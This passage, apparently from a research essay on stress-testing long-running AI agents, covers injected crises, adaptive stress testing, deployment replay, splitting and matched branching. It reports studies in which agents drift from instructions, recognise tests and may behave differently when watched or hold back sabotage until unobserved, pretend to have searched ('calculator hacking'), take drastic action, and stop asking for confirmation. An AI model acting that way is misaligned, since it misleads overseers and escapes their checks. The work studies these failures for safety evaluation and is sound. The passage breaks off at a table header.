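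*EconAI* (2026) has the opposite problem. It simulated an economy and inserted the March 2020 declaration of a COVID-19 emergency into every agent's prompt from that month onward. Through 2021, unemployment stayed higher than in a matched run without the declaration. But the declaration was still in every prompt, so the event never ended, and the run can't show an effect that outlasted it. A phishing email for the office agent should arrive once, through the normal inbox, and the agent's software should then store or discard it like any other message.

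The timing of an injection matters because the same email may have more influence on an agent with an empty folder than on one with thousands of notes. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) divides each experiment into a check of normal behaviour, the fault and a second check, and sets the length of each stage in advance. For a long-running agent, the first stage also has to build up a realistic memory. The laboratory should vary the moment of injection between runs, since a result may hold only for the moment tested. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates its fault schedules from fixed random seeds and uses the same seeds for every system it compares, so that the systems face matched faults.

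That study also varies what it calls intensity from 0 to 0.5, and treats values above 0.3 as high stress. Intensity applies to each step in which the agent uses a tool, so longer tasks contain more faults. If each step has a 10% chance of a fault, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one. It is better to vary the severity and number of triggering events separately. A laboratory could place one event in each run and write it at four levels of severity, from a supplier's casual request to a forged legal threat, to find the level at which the agent's behavior starts to change. It could also place several events in each run to study their combined effects, but a learning agent may then come to treat crises as normal.

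The basic control is a matched run without the event. A second control replaces the event with a neutral message of the same length, because any long, unusual message uses up context and may crowd out other notes. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, used controls of this kind in an experiment on false claims. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then told the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Shnaidman measured the remaining effect as

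$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

where $w$ is the wrong answer, $p_{\text{after}}$ is the probability the model gives it after the pressure ends, and $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the probability it gives the same answer in a conversation without pressure. Subtracting the second term matters because some wrong answers are tempting anyway.

Shnaidman tested seven small open-weight models on two sets of 500 questions, giving fourteen combinations. For Mistral-7B on the harder set, the remaining effect was 0.66 out of a maximum of 1. Having the user retract the claim, giving a stronger instruction to ignore it, or asking the model to check itself restored normal behaviour in only two or three combinations, while deleting the conversation restored it in all fourteen. The effect outlasted the pressure only while the text remained in view. A laboratory therefore has to keep, summarise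 or delete an event's record exactly as the deployed agent would.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) comes closer to measuring lasting value change. Its experiment edited an agent's written description of itself to favour action over caution, then restored the original. A score for the new trait rose from 2.0 in the control condition to 7.0 after the edit, and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift, (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, therefore remained. But this was a direct edit to the agent's files, and an agent might never make such an edit itself after a crisis.

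A laboratory doesn't know beforehand how quickly changes will fade, so it doesn't know how long to keep measuring. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a relapse or death, suits this problem. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung applied it in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* to 84,540 runs in which an agent could wait for a reward or claim it at any of 20 steps. They estimated the share of agents still waiting at each step and how stress and other conditions affected the risk that an agent would claim the reward. A laboratory could use the same method to plot the share of changed agents that remain changed after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary interactions. If a run ends while the agent is still changed, the laboratory would record that the change lasted at least that long, without assuming it is permanent.

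A stress test also needs enough runs to detect an event's effect. If 20% of agents change after an event and 5% of control agents change without one, a laboratory needs about 75 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten runs per group, there is an 11% chance that no agent exposed to the event changes.

### Searching for the most probable failure

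A designer who chooses events by hand may miss a sequence of fairly ordinary ones that does more damage than a dramatic crisis. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) automates the choice by searching for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

The search takes place in a simulator that contains the system under test and its environment. The environment includes disturbances, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, and a model gives the probability of each one. At every step a second program, the adversary, chooses a disturbance. The simulator moves forward and reports how probable that disturbance was, whether the system has failed and, if not, how close it came. The run stops at a failure or a time limit. Over many runs the adversary learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it adjusts its choices to earn more reward. The reward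 at each step is

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the state of the simulator, $x$ is the disturbance, $R_E$ is a large bonus for failure, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing. The sum of $\log p(x \mid s)$ over a run is the log probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. A large enough bonus makes the adversary look for a failure first and then for the most probable way to cause it. The miss distance guides the adversary before it has found any failure, because a near miss scores better than an uneventful run.

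For example, suppose the office agent fails if it pays a fraudster, failure earns a bonus of 100, and the miss distance is 50 whenever the agent pays nobody. The ordinary messages can be ignored because they add about the same amount to every sequence. A forged supplier email (1 in 1,000) followed by an impatient manager's "just pay it" (1 in 50) has a probability of 1 in 50,000, and scores 100 − 10.8 = 89.2 if the agent pays. A simultaneous takeover of the finance director's mailbox and the bank's telephone line has a probability of one in a trillion, and scores 100 − 27.6 = 72.4 if the agent pays. The search therefore ranks the forged email sequence higher, even if the takeover would lose far more money.

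Lee and colleagues contrast this with falsification, which looks for the failure that most severely violates a safety requirement, regardless of its probability. Such a search can keep returning failures that no software could avoid. Their example is an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. But falsification is the better choice for hostile encounters, because an attacker who studies the agent will use whatever works best, however rarely it would arise by accident. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to favour failures that are both severe and probable.

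Lee and colleagues used their method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and reported the most probable near-collisions to its developers. They had no access to the software's internal state, so their adversary chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and could return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the start. They also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for events that cause only one to fail. A developer could use it to check whether a new memory design has weaknesses the old one lacked.

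One drawback of the method for long-running agents is that it needs probabilities for the disturbances, which brings back part of the problem that injection avoids. It can tolerate some errors in them. If every event rate is wrong by the same factor, sequences with the same number of events keep their order in the ranking. The most probable sequence can also be a poor guide to total risk, because a thousand differently worded emails, each improbable, may together be more likely than that sequence. The search also needs many runs. If a run of 3,000 interactions takes a day, a search with 1,000 runs takes 1,000 machine-days, and every run has to continue long enough after the event to show whether a change lasts.

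*ASTPrompter* (2024) avoids long runs by applying the method to short exchanges. It trains one language model to write probable text that leads another model to produce unsafe text. This measures the immediate reply. Published tests of what an agent remembers afterwards do not yet use the method.

### What agent studies have measured

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in random order and a standing instruction to favour one value over another. In one experiment, they instructed the agent to send out raw user records, on the grounds that these were more useful than anonymised ones. The agent then encountered code comments in favour of privacy, which ranged in tone from a colleague's tip to a notice about external auditors. The researchers tested three pairs of values in both directions on three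 models, with ten runs per condition, and compared each condition with runs that had no such comments.

GPT-5 mini almost always broke the instruction to send raw records when the comments were present, and almost never when they were absent. When the instruction favoured speed over security checks, the model's violation rate under pressure reached 100% by the ninth task. Most of the drift was towards privacy and security, so many of the violations would be welcome on privacy grounds, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Saebo and colleagues never removed the comments, so their experiment measured the response to continuing pressure. Testing for lasting change would require moving the agents to a project without the comments afterwards.

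The main experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* puts models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders send messages urging them to cut emissions. Over 30 steps and ten repetitions, the newer models kept almost perfectly to the profit goal. The researchers then let each model take over a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted, and measured the next ten steps. Several models continued the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients by insurance status despite pressure to rank them by medical need, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after a takeover.

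This is only a partial test of persistence, because the drifted history stayed in the model's context, the pressure continued, and another model had made the earlier decisions. The drift score can also reflect old holdings. In a longer version where the assigned goal changed midway, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited. A further experiment used each model's own history. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the record of their earlier behaviour was still in their context.

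*Crisis-Bench* (Lin, Ran and colleagues, 2026) puts a model through a whole crisis as a company's public relations officer. It has 80 storylines from eight industries, each lasting seven simulated days. Each storyline has a fixed pool of 15 possible events, such as an internal discovery, a leak or a public protest. A second model picks the most plausible next event among those whose conditions are met, and each event can happen only once. Lin and colleagues chose a fixed pool over freely generated events because otherwise one tested model might face a trivial crisis and another an impossible one.

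A fixed pool makes comparisons fairer, but models can still face different crises because the next event depends on what the model has done so far. For example, some protests happen only if the company denies responsibility. The simulated share price starts at $100 in every storyline, and the average final price across the 12 models tested ranged from $32.88 for Qwen3-Next-80b to $68.44 for GPT-5.1. These prices come from a formula that Lin and colleagues designed and scores that GPT-5-mini assigned, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting real losses. The simulation ends on the seventh day without a return to ordinary work, so all the measurements concern conduct during the crisis.

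*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose AI inhabitants have persistent memories and run continuously. Experimenters can make one agent go rogue, send phishing attacks, or stage a sudden shortage or infrastructure failure, then watch whether the damage spreads and whether the population recovers.

Their published 15-day study reports no injected events. It compares five towns of ten agents each that differ only in the underlying model. All ten agents in the Claude town survived, with no recorded crimes, while all ten in the Grok town died within four days. These differences arose under everyday conditions, so the study doesn't measure how agents respond to an injected event or whether the effects last. To test for lasting effects, one could run two identical towns, stage a phishing attack in one on day five, and compare the agents' unrelated decisions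 over the remaining ten days.

### When an injected event looks like a test

The main objection to injection is that an agent may recognize a staged crisis and handle it differently from a real one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

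Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mix of test and real transcripts and asked which were which. They scored the answers by the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. Models may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones.

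The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. But *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, reports that adding one sentence saying the prompt was a test greatly reduced the bias in almost every model tried. This is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed what the model was told instead of comparing models that happened to mention testing with models that didn't. However, a vague suspicion of being tested may have a smaller effect than the explicit statement used in that study.

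Long runs make the problem harder because an agent may save its suspicion. If it notes that a supplier's email "looked like a security drill", that note can influence its behaviour for weeks, and the laboratory would then be measuring the lasting effect of a test rather than of a fraud. A matched control run doesn't cancel the bias, because only the run with the event contains the suspicious message.

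The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the users and simulates the results of another model's actions. By default, the simulating model often invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the team inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends in normal use and copied its tools, its pattern of requests and how it manages context.

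To check the result, they summarised real tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code and ran them in the simulation. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. On these ordinary tasks, the simulation was nearly indistinguishable from real use. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

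It was much less successful on the sabotage scenarios. All the models given this comparison could still tell them from real work, often citing unusually sensitive situations or unusually high stakes. Without being asked, the pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but they warn that a model might hold back until it was confident of not being caught. They measured conduct within each task, and no agent carried anything into later work.

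Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool, from suspicion caused by the task. Better simulation can remove the first, but the second may be unavoidable, since a crisis is unusual wherever it happens. If a real crisis would make the deployed agent equally suspicious, though, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to what it would do. An injected event should therefore be about as strange as the real one, and the laboratory only has to remove any strangeness added by the staging.

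Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated transcripts more realistic to newer models in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. For every message or tool result, their simulator writes four candidates, revises each one twice using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and keeps the one that looks most like real use. They measured how often the tested model judged a simulated transcript more realistic than a real one, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. With this procedure, the rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The procedure takes about as much compute as extending each conversation from 30 turns to 235. In a long run, a laboratory could avoid most of this extra compute by using the procedure only for the injected event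 and the few messages around it.

Greater realism also changed the test results. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that were stated openly, but went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour, largely because the realistic versions no longer combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact, which together had led it to take drastic action. Making a scenario more realistic can therefore remove the event that the laboratory meant to inject, so someone has to check afterwards that the event is still there.

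A laboratory can also test whether awareness affects its results by using the method from *Value Leakage* and telling the agent in half of the event runs that the event is a test. If the agent behaves very differently in those runs, awareness matters, and the unannounced runs need closer study. If it behaves the same, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may already have recognised the test in the unannounced runs.

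## Keeping natural event rates through replay and branching

Replay runs a new model on messages that real customers sent to an earlier model during deployment, so odd demands and crises turn up as often as they did in real use. These messages also have no staging for the model to notice, whereas a staged crisis may look like a test.

Keeping natural event rates avoids several sources of error. Every result has equal weight, so no single run can dominate the estimate, and the laboratory doesn't need to know how often each event happens. Real logs also contain details that a designer would struggle to invent, such as a client who writes twice in an hour or a manager who puts a reckless request in a message about lunch. If the recorded stretch is long enough, a learning agent gets the right amount of ordinary work between events. An estimate at natural rates is a forecast of what users will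 see, so the developer can check it by taking the same measurement after release.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a large test of replay, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The team takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and cuts each conversation off after the sampled message. The candidate model, which is awaiting release, then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Next, the team sets a fixed grading prompt for each behaviour it wants to track, and the share of replies that a grading model flags is the forecast rate for that behaviour. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the rates.

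The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only users who let it use their data to improve models. The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task.

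OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that much would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were about ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These came after release but, most importantly, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

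Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 harmful-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so for 7. It was harder to beat the simple forecast that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation did better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66), but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So replay seems to be most useful when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

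The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that any mismatch with the real rate had to come from the simulation. To isolate the effect of using an older model's history, they compared these replies with those GPT-5.4 gave when replayed on conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

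This is encouraging for tests of long-running agents, because a laboratory would have to start many of them from a memory that an older model wrote. But a chat history influences an agent much less than a folder of notes it consults every day, and nobody has repeated the comparison with such a folder.

GPT-5.2 rarely took replayed conversations for tests. When asked to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, against 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations. In its own reasoning, the model mentioned a test of its alignment in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones. It mentioned such a test 26.8% of the time in a set of evaluations designed to tempt models into scheming.

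Agents that use tools are harder to replay. If the old model opened one file and the candidate opens another, there is no recorded result for the second file. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model write the tool results. They gave it the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, asking a judge to pick the real ending from a pair in which the other was simulated. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% with all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

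OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A later note on the card warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for data two or three years old. But in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agentic work were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two-thirds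 of their sample had no more than two user messages. They call for public data from interactions that span several sessions. A test of lasting change would need such data too.

### What replay misses

OpenAI puts the lower limit on event rates in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The hypothetical office agent meets a triggering event once per 60,000 interactions, so a sample of 1.3 million interactions would contain about 22 such events. But if a fifth of them cause a lasting value change, such changes begin only once per 300,000 interactions, a rate below the limit. For even rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling interactions that are likely to go wrong and correcting with importance weights.

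The simulation also stops after the candidate writes a single reply, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. Nothing in the reply enters a memory or affects a later task. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting misbehaviour in chat replies, which depends mostly on the conversation so far. A one-reply simulation can't detect a lasting value change, but at most could catch the first step. For example, a laboratory could replay the message in which a user waives a check and see whether the candidate tries to save a standing rule.

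Letting the replay run on has two drawbacks. First, the more the candidate's behaviour departs from the old model's, the less of the log the laboratory can use. Some recorded material, such as suppliers' invoices and fraudsters' phishing emails, would still fit because it arrives whatever the agent does. But if the candidate asks its manager a question that the old model never asked, the log contains no answer, and another model has to make one up. Second, a complete replay of six months still takes two months of computing and contains only three events on average.

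The natural rate is also somewhat uncertain, because a log from March covers only March and the rate may differ in other months. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts in that period.

### Splitting

Splitting saves computing without changing either the agent or the rate at which events reach it. Finkel and O'Gorman (2024) describe the method in *Bringing statistics to storylines*. It runs a group of simulations forward, copies those that have made the most progress towards the rare outcome, discards the rest, and repeats. Each copy has a fraction of its parent's weight, so the copying doesn't inflate the final estimate.

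Suppose the office agent can come to pay invoices without approval in three stages. First it notes that a manager waived approval once. Then it rewrites the note as a standing rule, and finally it applies the rule to a supplier that the manager never mentioned. Call these stages $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the stage probabilities:

$$P(L_3) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\,P(L_3 \mid L_2)$$

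Suppose the outcome is the last of three stages, and a run has a 0.1 chance of reaching each stage from the one before. The outcome then has a probability of 0.001. The laboratory starts 100 runs, and about ten reach the first stage. It saves those ten at that point, makes ten copies of each, and continues all 100. About ten of these reach the second stage, and the laboratory copies them in the same way. After three rounds it has used 300 partial runs and has about ten examples of the outcome. With 300 complete runs and no splitting, it would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one. If all the copies behaved independently, plain sampling would need about 3,400 complete runs to estimate the probability as precisely. The real gain is smaller because copies of the same run share everything that happened before the split.

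*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, specifies that each saved checkpoint must contain everything the simulator needs to restart. It also describes an adaptive version that sets the stages during the run, typically by keeping a fixed fraction of the most advanced runs. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) cites a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and others, which suggests choosing the number of copies so that the population stays stable. In the example above, ten copies per survivor keep the population at about 100. Twenty copies would double it at every stage, and five would halve it.

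Liu and colleagues adapted a related technique, the weighted ensemble, to language models in October 2026. The model writes many replies to one prompt in parallel. At set points, the method pauses them, sorts the unfinished replies into groups, and gives every group about the same number of copies. Each group keeps its total weight, split equally among its copies.

For example, suppose 100 half-finished replies each have a weight of 0.01, and five of them have turned hostile. The hostile group has a total weight of 0.05. If the next set of 100 has 50 hostile copies, each of those has a weight of 0.001, and each of the 50 non-hostile replies has a weight of 0.019. If ten of the hostile copies end in abuse and no other reply does, the estimated probability of abuse is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

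Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method sorts the replies, but the sorting greatly affects precision. On one story prompt, the model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of writing something toxic. Sorting by the model's internal activations at first and by a toxicity score later made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout made it less than half as efficient, because the opening of a story seldom contains anything toxic. Random sorting was about a fifth as efficient, and around nine in ten repetitions gave an estimate of zero.

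The samples remain useful if the target changes, which is an advantage over steering the model towards a target. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity after sampling had finished and reused the same stories. At the lowest threshold, the versions that began with internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference probability, while two methods that had concentrated on the original target gave estimates about 60% too low. This matters because a laboratory might well revise its definition of lasting value change after seeing the first results.

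All these experiments took place within single replies. To work over months of agent use, the method would need a measure of progress based on the agent's state, such as the number of notes that waive a check, or a saved copy's answers to test questions about its memory. If the measure is poor, splitting can be worse than doing nothing, as the random sorting was.

### Events that arrive without warning

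Splitting also requires signs of the rare outcome to appear early enough for the copied simulations to diverge before it happens. Weather researchers have had trouble with this when studying rainstorms. A hot summer builds up over weeks, so it makes sense to copy a simulation that is warm in June. Heavy rain, however, can start and stop within hours. If the method copies a simulation when the rain picks up, the storm ends before the copies can diverge much, and they all contain nearly the same storm.

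Finkel and O'Gorman solve this by making the copies from a point before the storm, with small changes. The method rejects copies that never produce a storm, but the others differ enough to be informative. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, this was about ten times as efficient as plain simulation. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) applies the approach to temperature and daily rainfall in a global climate model. How far back to go has been partly guesswork. In *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations*, Finkel (2026) derives a rule for two very simple chaotic systems, which is to allow the time a small change needs to grow to the scale of the event. If a change doubles at each step and must grow a thousandfold, that takes about ten steps.

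Going back works for a storm because the earlier atmosphere already contains the conditions that lead to it. A phishing email, by contrast, depends on a fraudster deciding to write it, and nothing in the office agent's notes a week earlier makes that more or less likely. If the laboratory makes a hundred copies of the agent the week before, each copy has the same small chance of receiving the email as any other agent.

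Some crises build gradually. A client may grow steadily angrier over ten messages, and the laboratory can copy the run as the anger builds. Splitting can also be useful after a sudden event, since a note may take weeks to become a standing rule and each step is visible in the agent's files. But the laboratory first needs an agent that has been through the event, and the practical way to get one is to insert the event into the test.

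### Matched branching

Matched branching combines a supplied event with an otherwise natural history. The laboratory lets an agent work at natural event rates, saves its state, and makes two copies. One copy gets the event and the other gets an ordinary interaction. Both then continue with the same tasks, and at the end the laboratory compares how they handle unrelated work. Because the copies have the same past, earlier differences in memory can't explain a difference in how they handle that work.

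The saved state has to be complete. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, saves an agent's files and the matching context after every turn. If the files came from one turn and the context from another, the agent would remember work that its files didn't contain. Each copy of the agent writes its changes to a separate layer on top of the shared files, so copies can't affect each other or their parent. *BunshinRL* (2026) copies an agent's whole workspace, including the contents of working memory, and stores only what each copy changes. With these systems, branching a coding agent takes few resources. An office agent also needs its own copy of the inbox, the calendar and the payment system. Some of these belong to other companies, so the laboratory would have to simulate those, much as OpenAI simulates tools.

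The closest existing experiment removes an influence from an agent instead of adding one. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested which of an agent's memories was causing harmful behaviour. It restored the agent to the moment before an action and continued it twice, once with its memories intact and once after another model had rewritten a single memory to remove anything suspicious. Both continuations used the same model, tools, environment and random seed. It repeated this three times for each memory and took a majority vote on whether the rewrite had changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or rescued the task.

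Their example of an agent that books flights shows why the comparison is useful. One of its five memories looked suspicious but was harmless, while another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the second one stopped the leak of the user's credentials. However, testing five memories takes five extra continuations, and each one ended with the task. To test for lasting value change, the copies have to continue into other work.

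Sharing a random seed between twin runs helps less when the runs are long. Once their texts differ, their random choices no longer line up, and even two copies of the same agent can diverge by chance. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, and the laboratory has to compare rates over many pairs.

### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory runs ten office agents for 20,000 interactions each at natural event rates and saves each agent every 4,000 interactions. This gives 50 saved states, each of which is copied twice. One copy receives a forged supplier email and the other a genuine one, and both continue for 3,000 interactions. At thirty seconds per interaction, the experiment takes about 170 machine-days. Running each of the 100 copies from the start instead would take about 520.

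At the end, 14 of the 50 event copies show a lasting value change, and so do 2 of the 50 controls. The effect is

$$\frac{14}{50} - \frac{2}{50} = 0.28 - 0.04 = 0.24$$

If the copies were independent, the standard error would be about 0.07 and the 95% confidence interval roughly 0.10 to 0.38. But the five states saved from one agent resemble each other, so the true interval is probably wider.

If triggering events are independent and average three in six months, as before, the chance that at least one causes lasting change is

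$$1 - e^{-3 \times 0.24} = 51\%$$

If every deployment had exactly three events, the figure would be 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. It is lower here because some deployments have no events. Across the confidence interval for the effect alone, the figure ranges from 27% to 68%.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions, and the experiment tests hardly any of them. In the table, one assumption changes at a time and the rest stay the same.

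| Assumption | How it might fail | Chance of lasting change in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Events average three per deployment | The average is one, or nine | 21%, or 88% |
| The forged email is typical of real events | Half of real events are milder, with an effect of 0.05 | 35% |
| The saved states are typical | Events have no effect in the second half of the deployment, when the agent has more notes | 30% |
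| Change lasts until the end | Half of the changes fade | 30% |
| Events arrive independently | They arrive in close pairs | 47% |
| Earlier events don't alter the effect of later ones | After the first event, the effect rises to 0.5, or falls to 0.05 | 69%, or 30% |

The calculation also assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often in both groups, and that the agent's behaviour doesn't attract more events. The second assumption could easily fail, because a fraudster who succeeds once will probably write again. The calculation also slightly understates the effect of an event, because some of the event copies would have changed anyway. The chance that an event changes an agent that would otherwise have stayed the same is 0.24/0.96, or 0.25, which raises the six-month figure to 53%.

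### Testing pairs of events

Whether earlier events alter later ones is the assumption that branching can test most directly, because the laboratory can save the copies that have been through one event and branch them again. Take a forged email and a manager who says "just pay it". The test needs four groups of copies, one with both events, one with each event alone, and one with neither. If the events act independently, the share of copies that stay unchanged after both should be

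$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A\,s_B}{s_0}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares that stay unchanged after one event alone, and $s_0$ is the share that stay unchanged after neither. If each event alone leaves 72% unchanged and the controls are 96% unchanged, the prediction for both is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.96 = 54%. So 46% of the copies should change. If 33 of 50 change instead, or 66%, the events probably reinforce each other. Even that is only just convincing, since with 50 copies per group a gap of up to about 19 percentage points could be chance.

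A laboratory with ten types of event can't test every sequence this way. There are 100 possible sequences of two, because order matters and an event can repeat. It makes sense to begin with the pairs least likely to be independent. The forged email and the impatient manager are a good choice because the email leaves a false account number in the notes and the manager gives the agent a reason to use it. Two events may also be dependent if they involve the same person, or if they arrive so close together that the agent still has the first in context. An insulting message and a forged invoice that arrive a month apart can probably be tested later.

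The two control copies that changed without any event may be mistakes by the grader, in which case they have little bearing on the six-month figure. But if 4% of agents really do change during 3,000 ordinary interactions, and the changes last, then 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, or 91%, will have changed after 180,000 interactions without any triggering event. Two cases in 50 are too few to settle this, because they are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Running the control copies for longer would help, since the share of changed agents should grow if the drift is real, but stay at about 4% at each check if these are false alarms.

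## Whether single events or slow accumulation change an agent

If ordinary work gradually changes an agent, the absence of rare events from a compressed run matters little. The drift should appear in every run, and a laboratory can measure it after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 interactions to estimate the trend. If a single event can change the agent, there is no trend to measure beforehand. About 95% of the hypothetical office agent's short runs contain no triggering event, so they would look normal throughout.

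This disagreement affects how a laboratory should use its computing. A laboratory that expects agents to change through accumulation will want long runs of ordinary work, since a run of 3,000 interactions produces only about a sixtieth of the notes that six months would. One that expects single events to change them will prefer many short runs, each containing such an event.

The kind of change a study measures also matters. An agent that posts a contract to a supplier's old address has made a memory error. If it stops checking addresses at all, even in unrelated work, that is a lasting value change. Most research on agent memory measures errors, though some of it comes close to measuring values.

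### What one session can do

The best evidence for single events comes from Liang and colleagues, who gave five Claude models and GPT-5.6 a memory of one harmless session and observed the models' behavior in the next.

In the main experiment, the agent does one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The first time it asks for confirmation, the user objects in one of six ways, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finishes the chore and writes itself a note. Each model goes through 120 of these formation sessions, one for each combination of chore and objection.

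The agent then starts a fresh session with its own note, the full transcript of the chore, or no memory. The user now asks for something much more serious, such as a change to a payment system. Half of the 200 requests are about coding and half about everyday life, and in each case the agent would find a reason to check with the user if it looked at the details. A judge model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent went ahead without asking, averaged over the two kinds of request.

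| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
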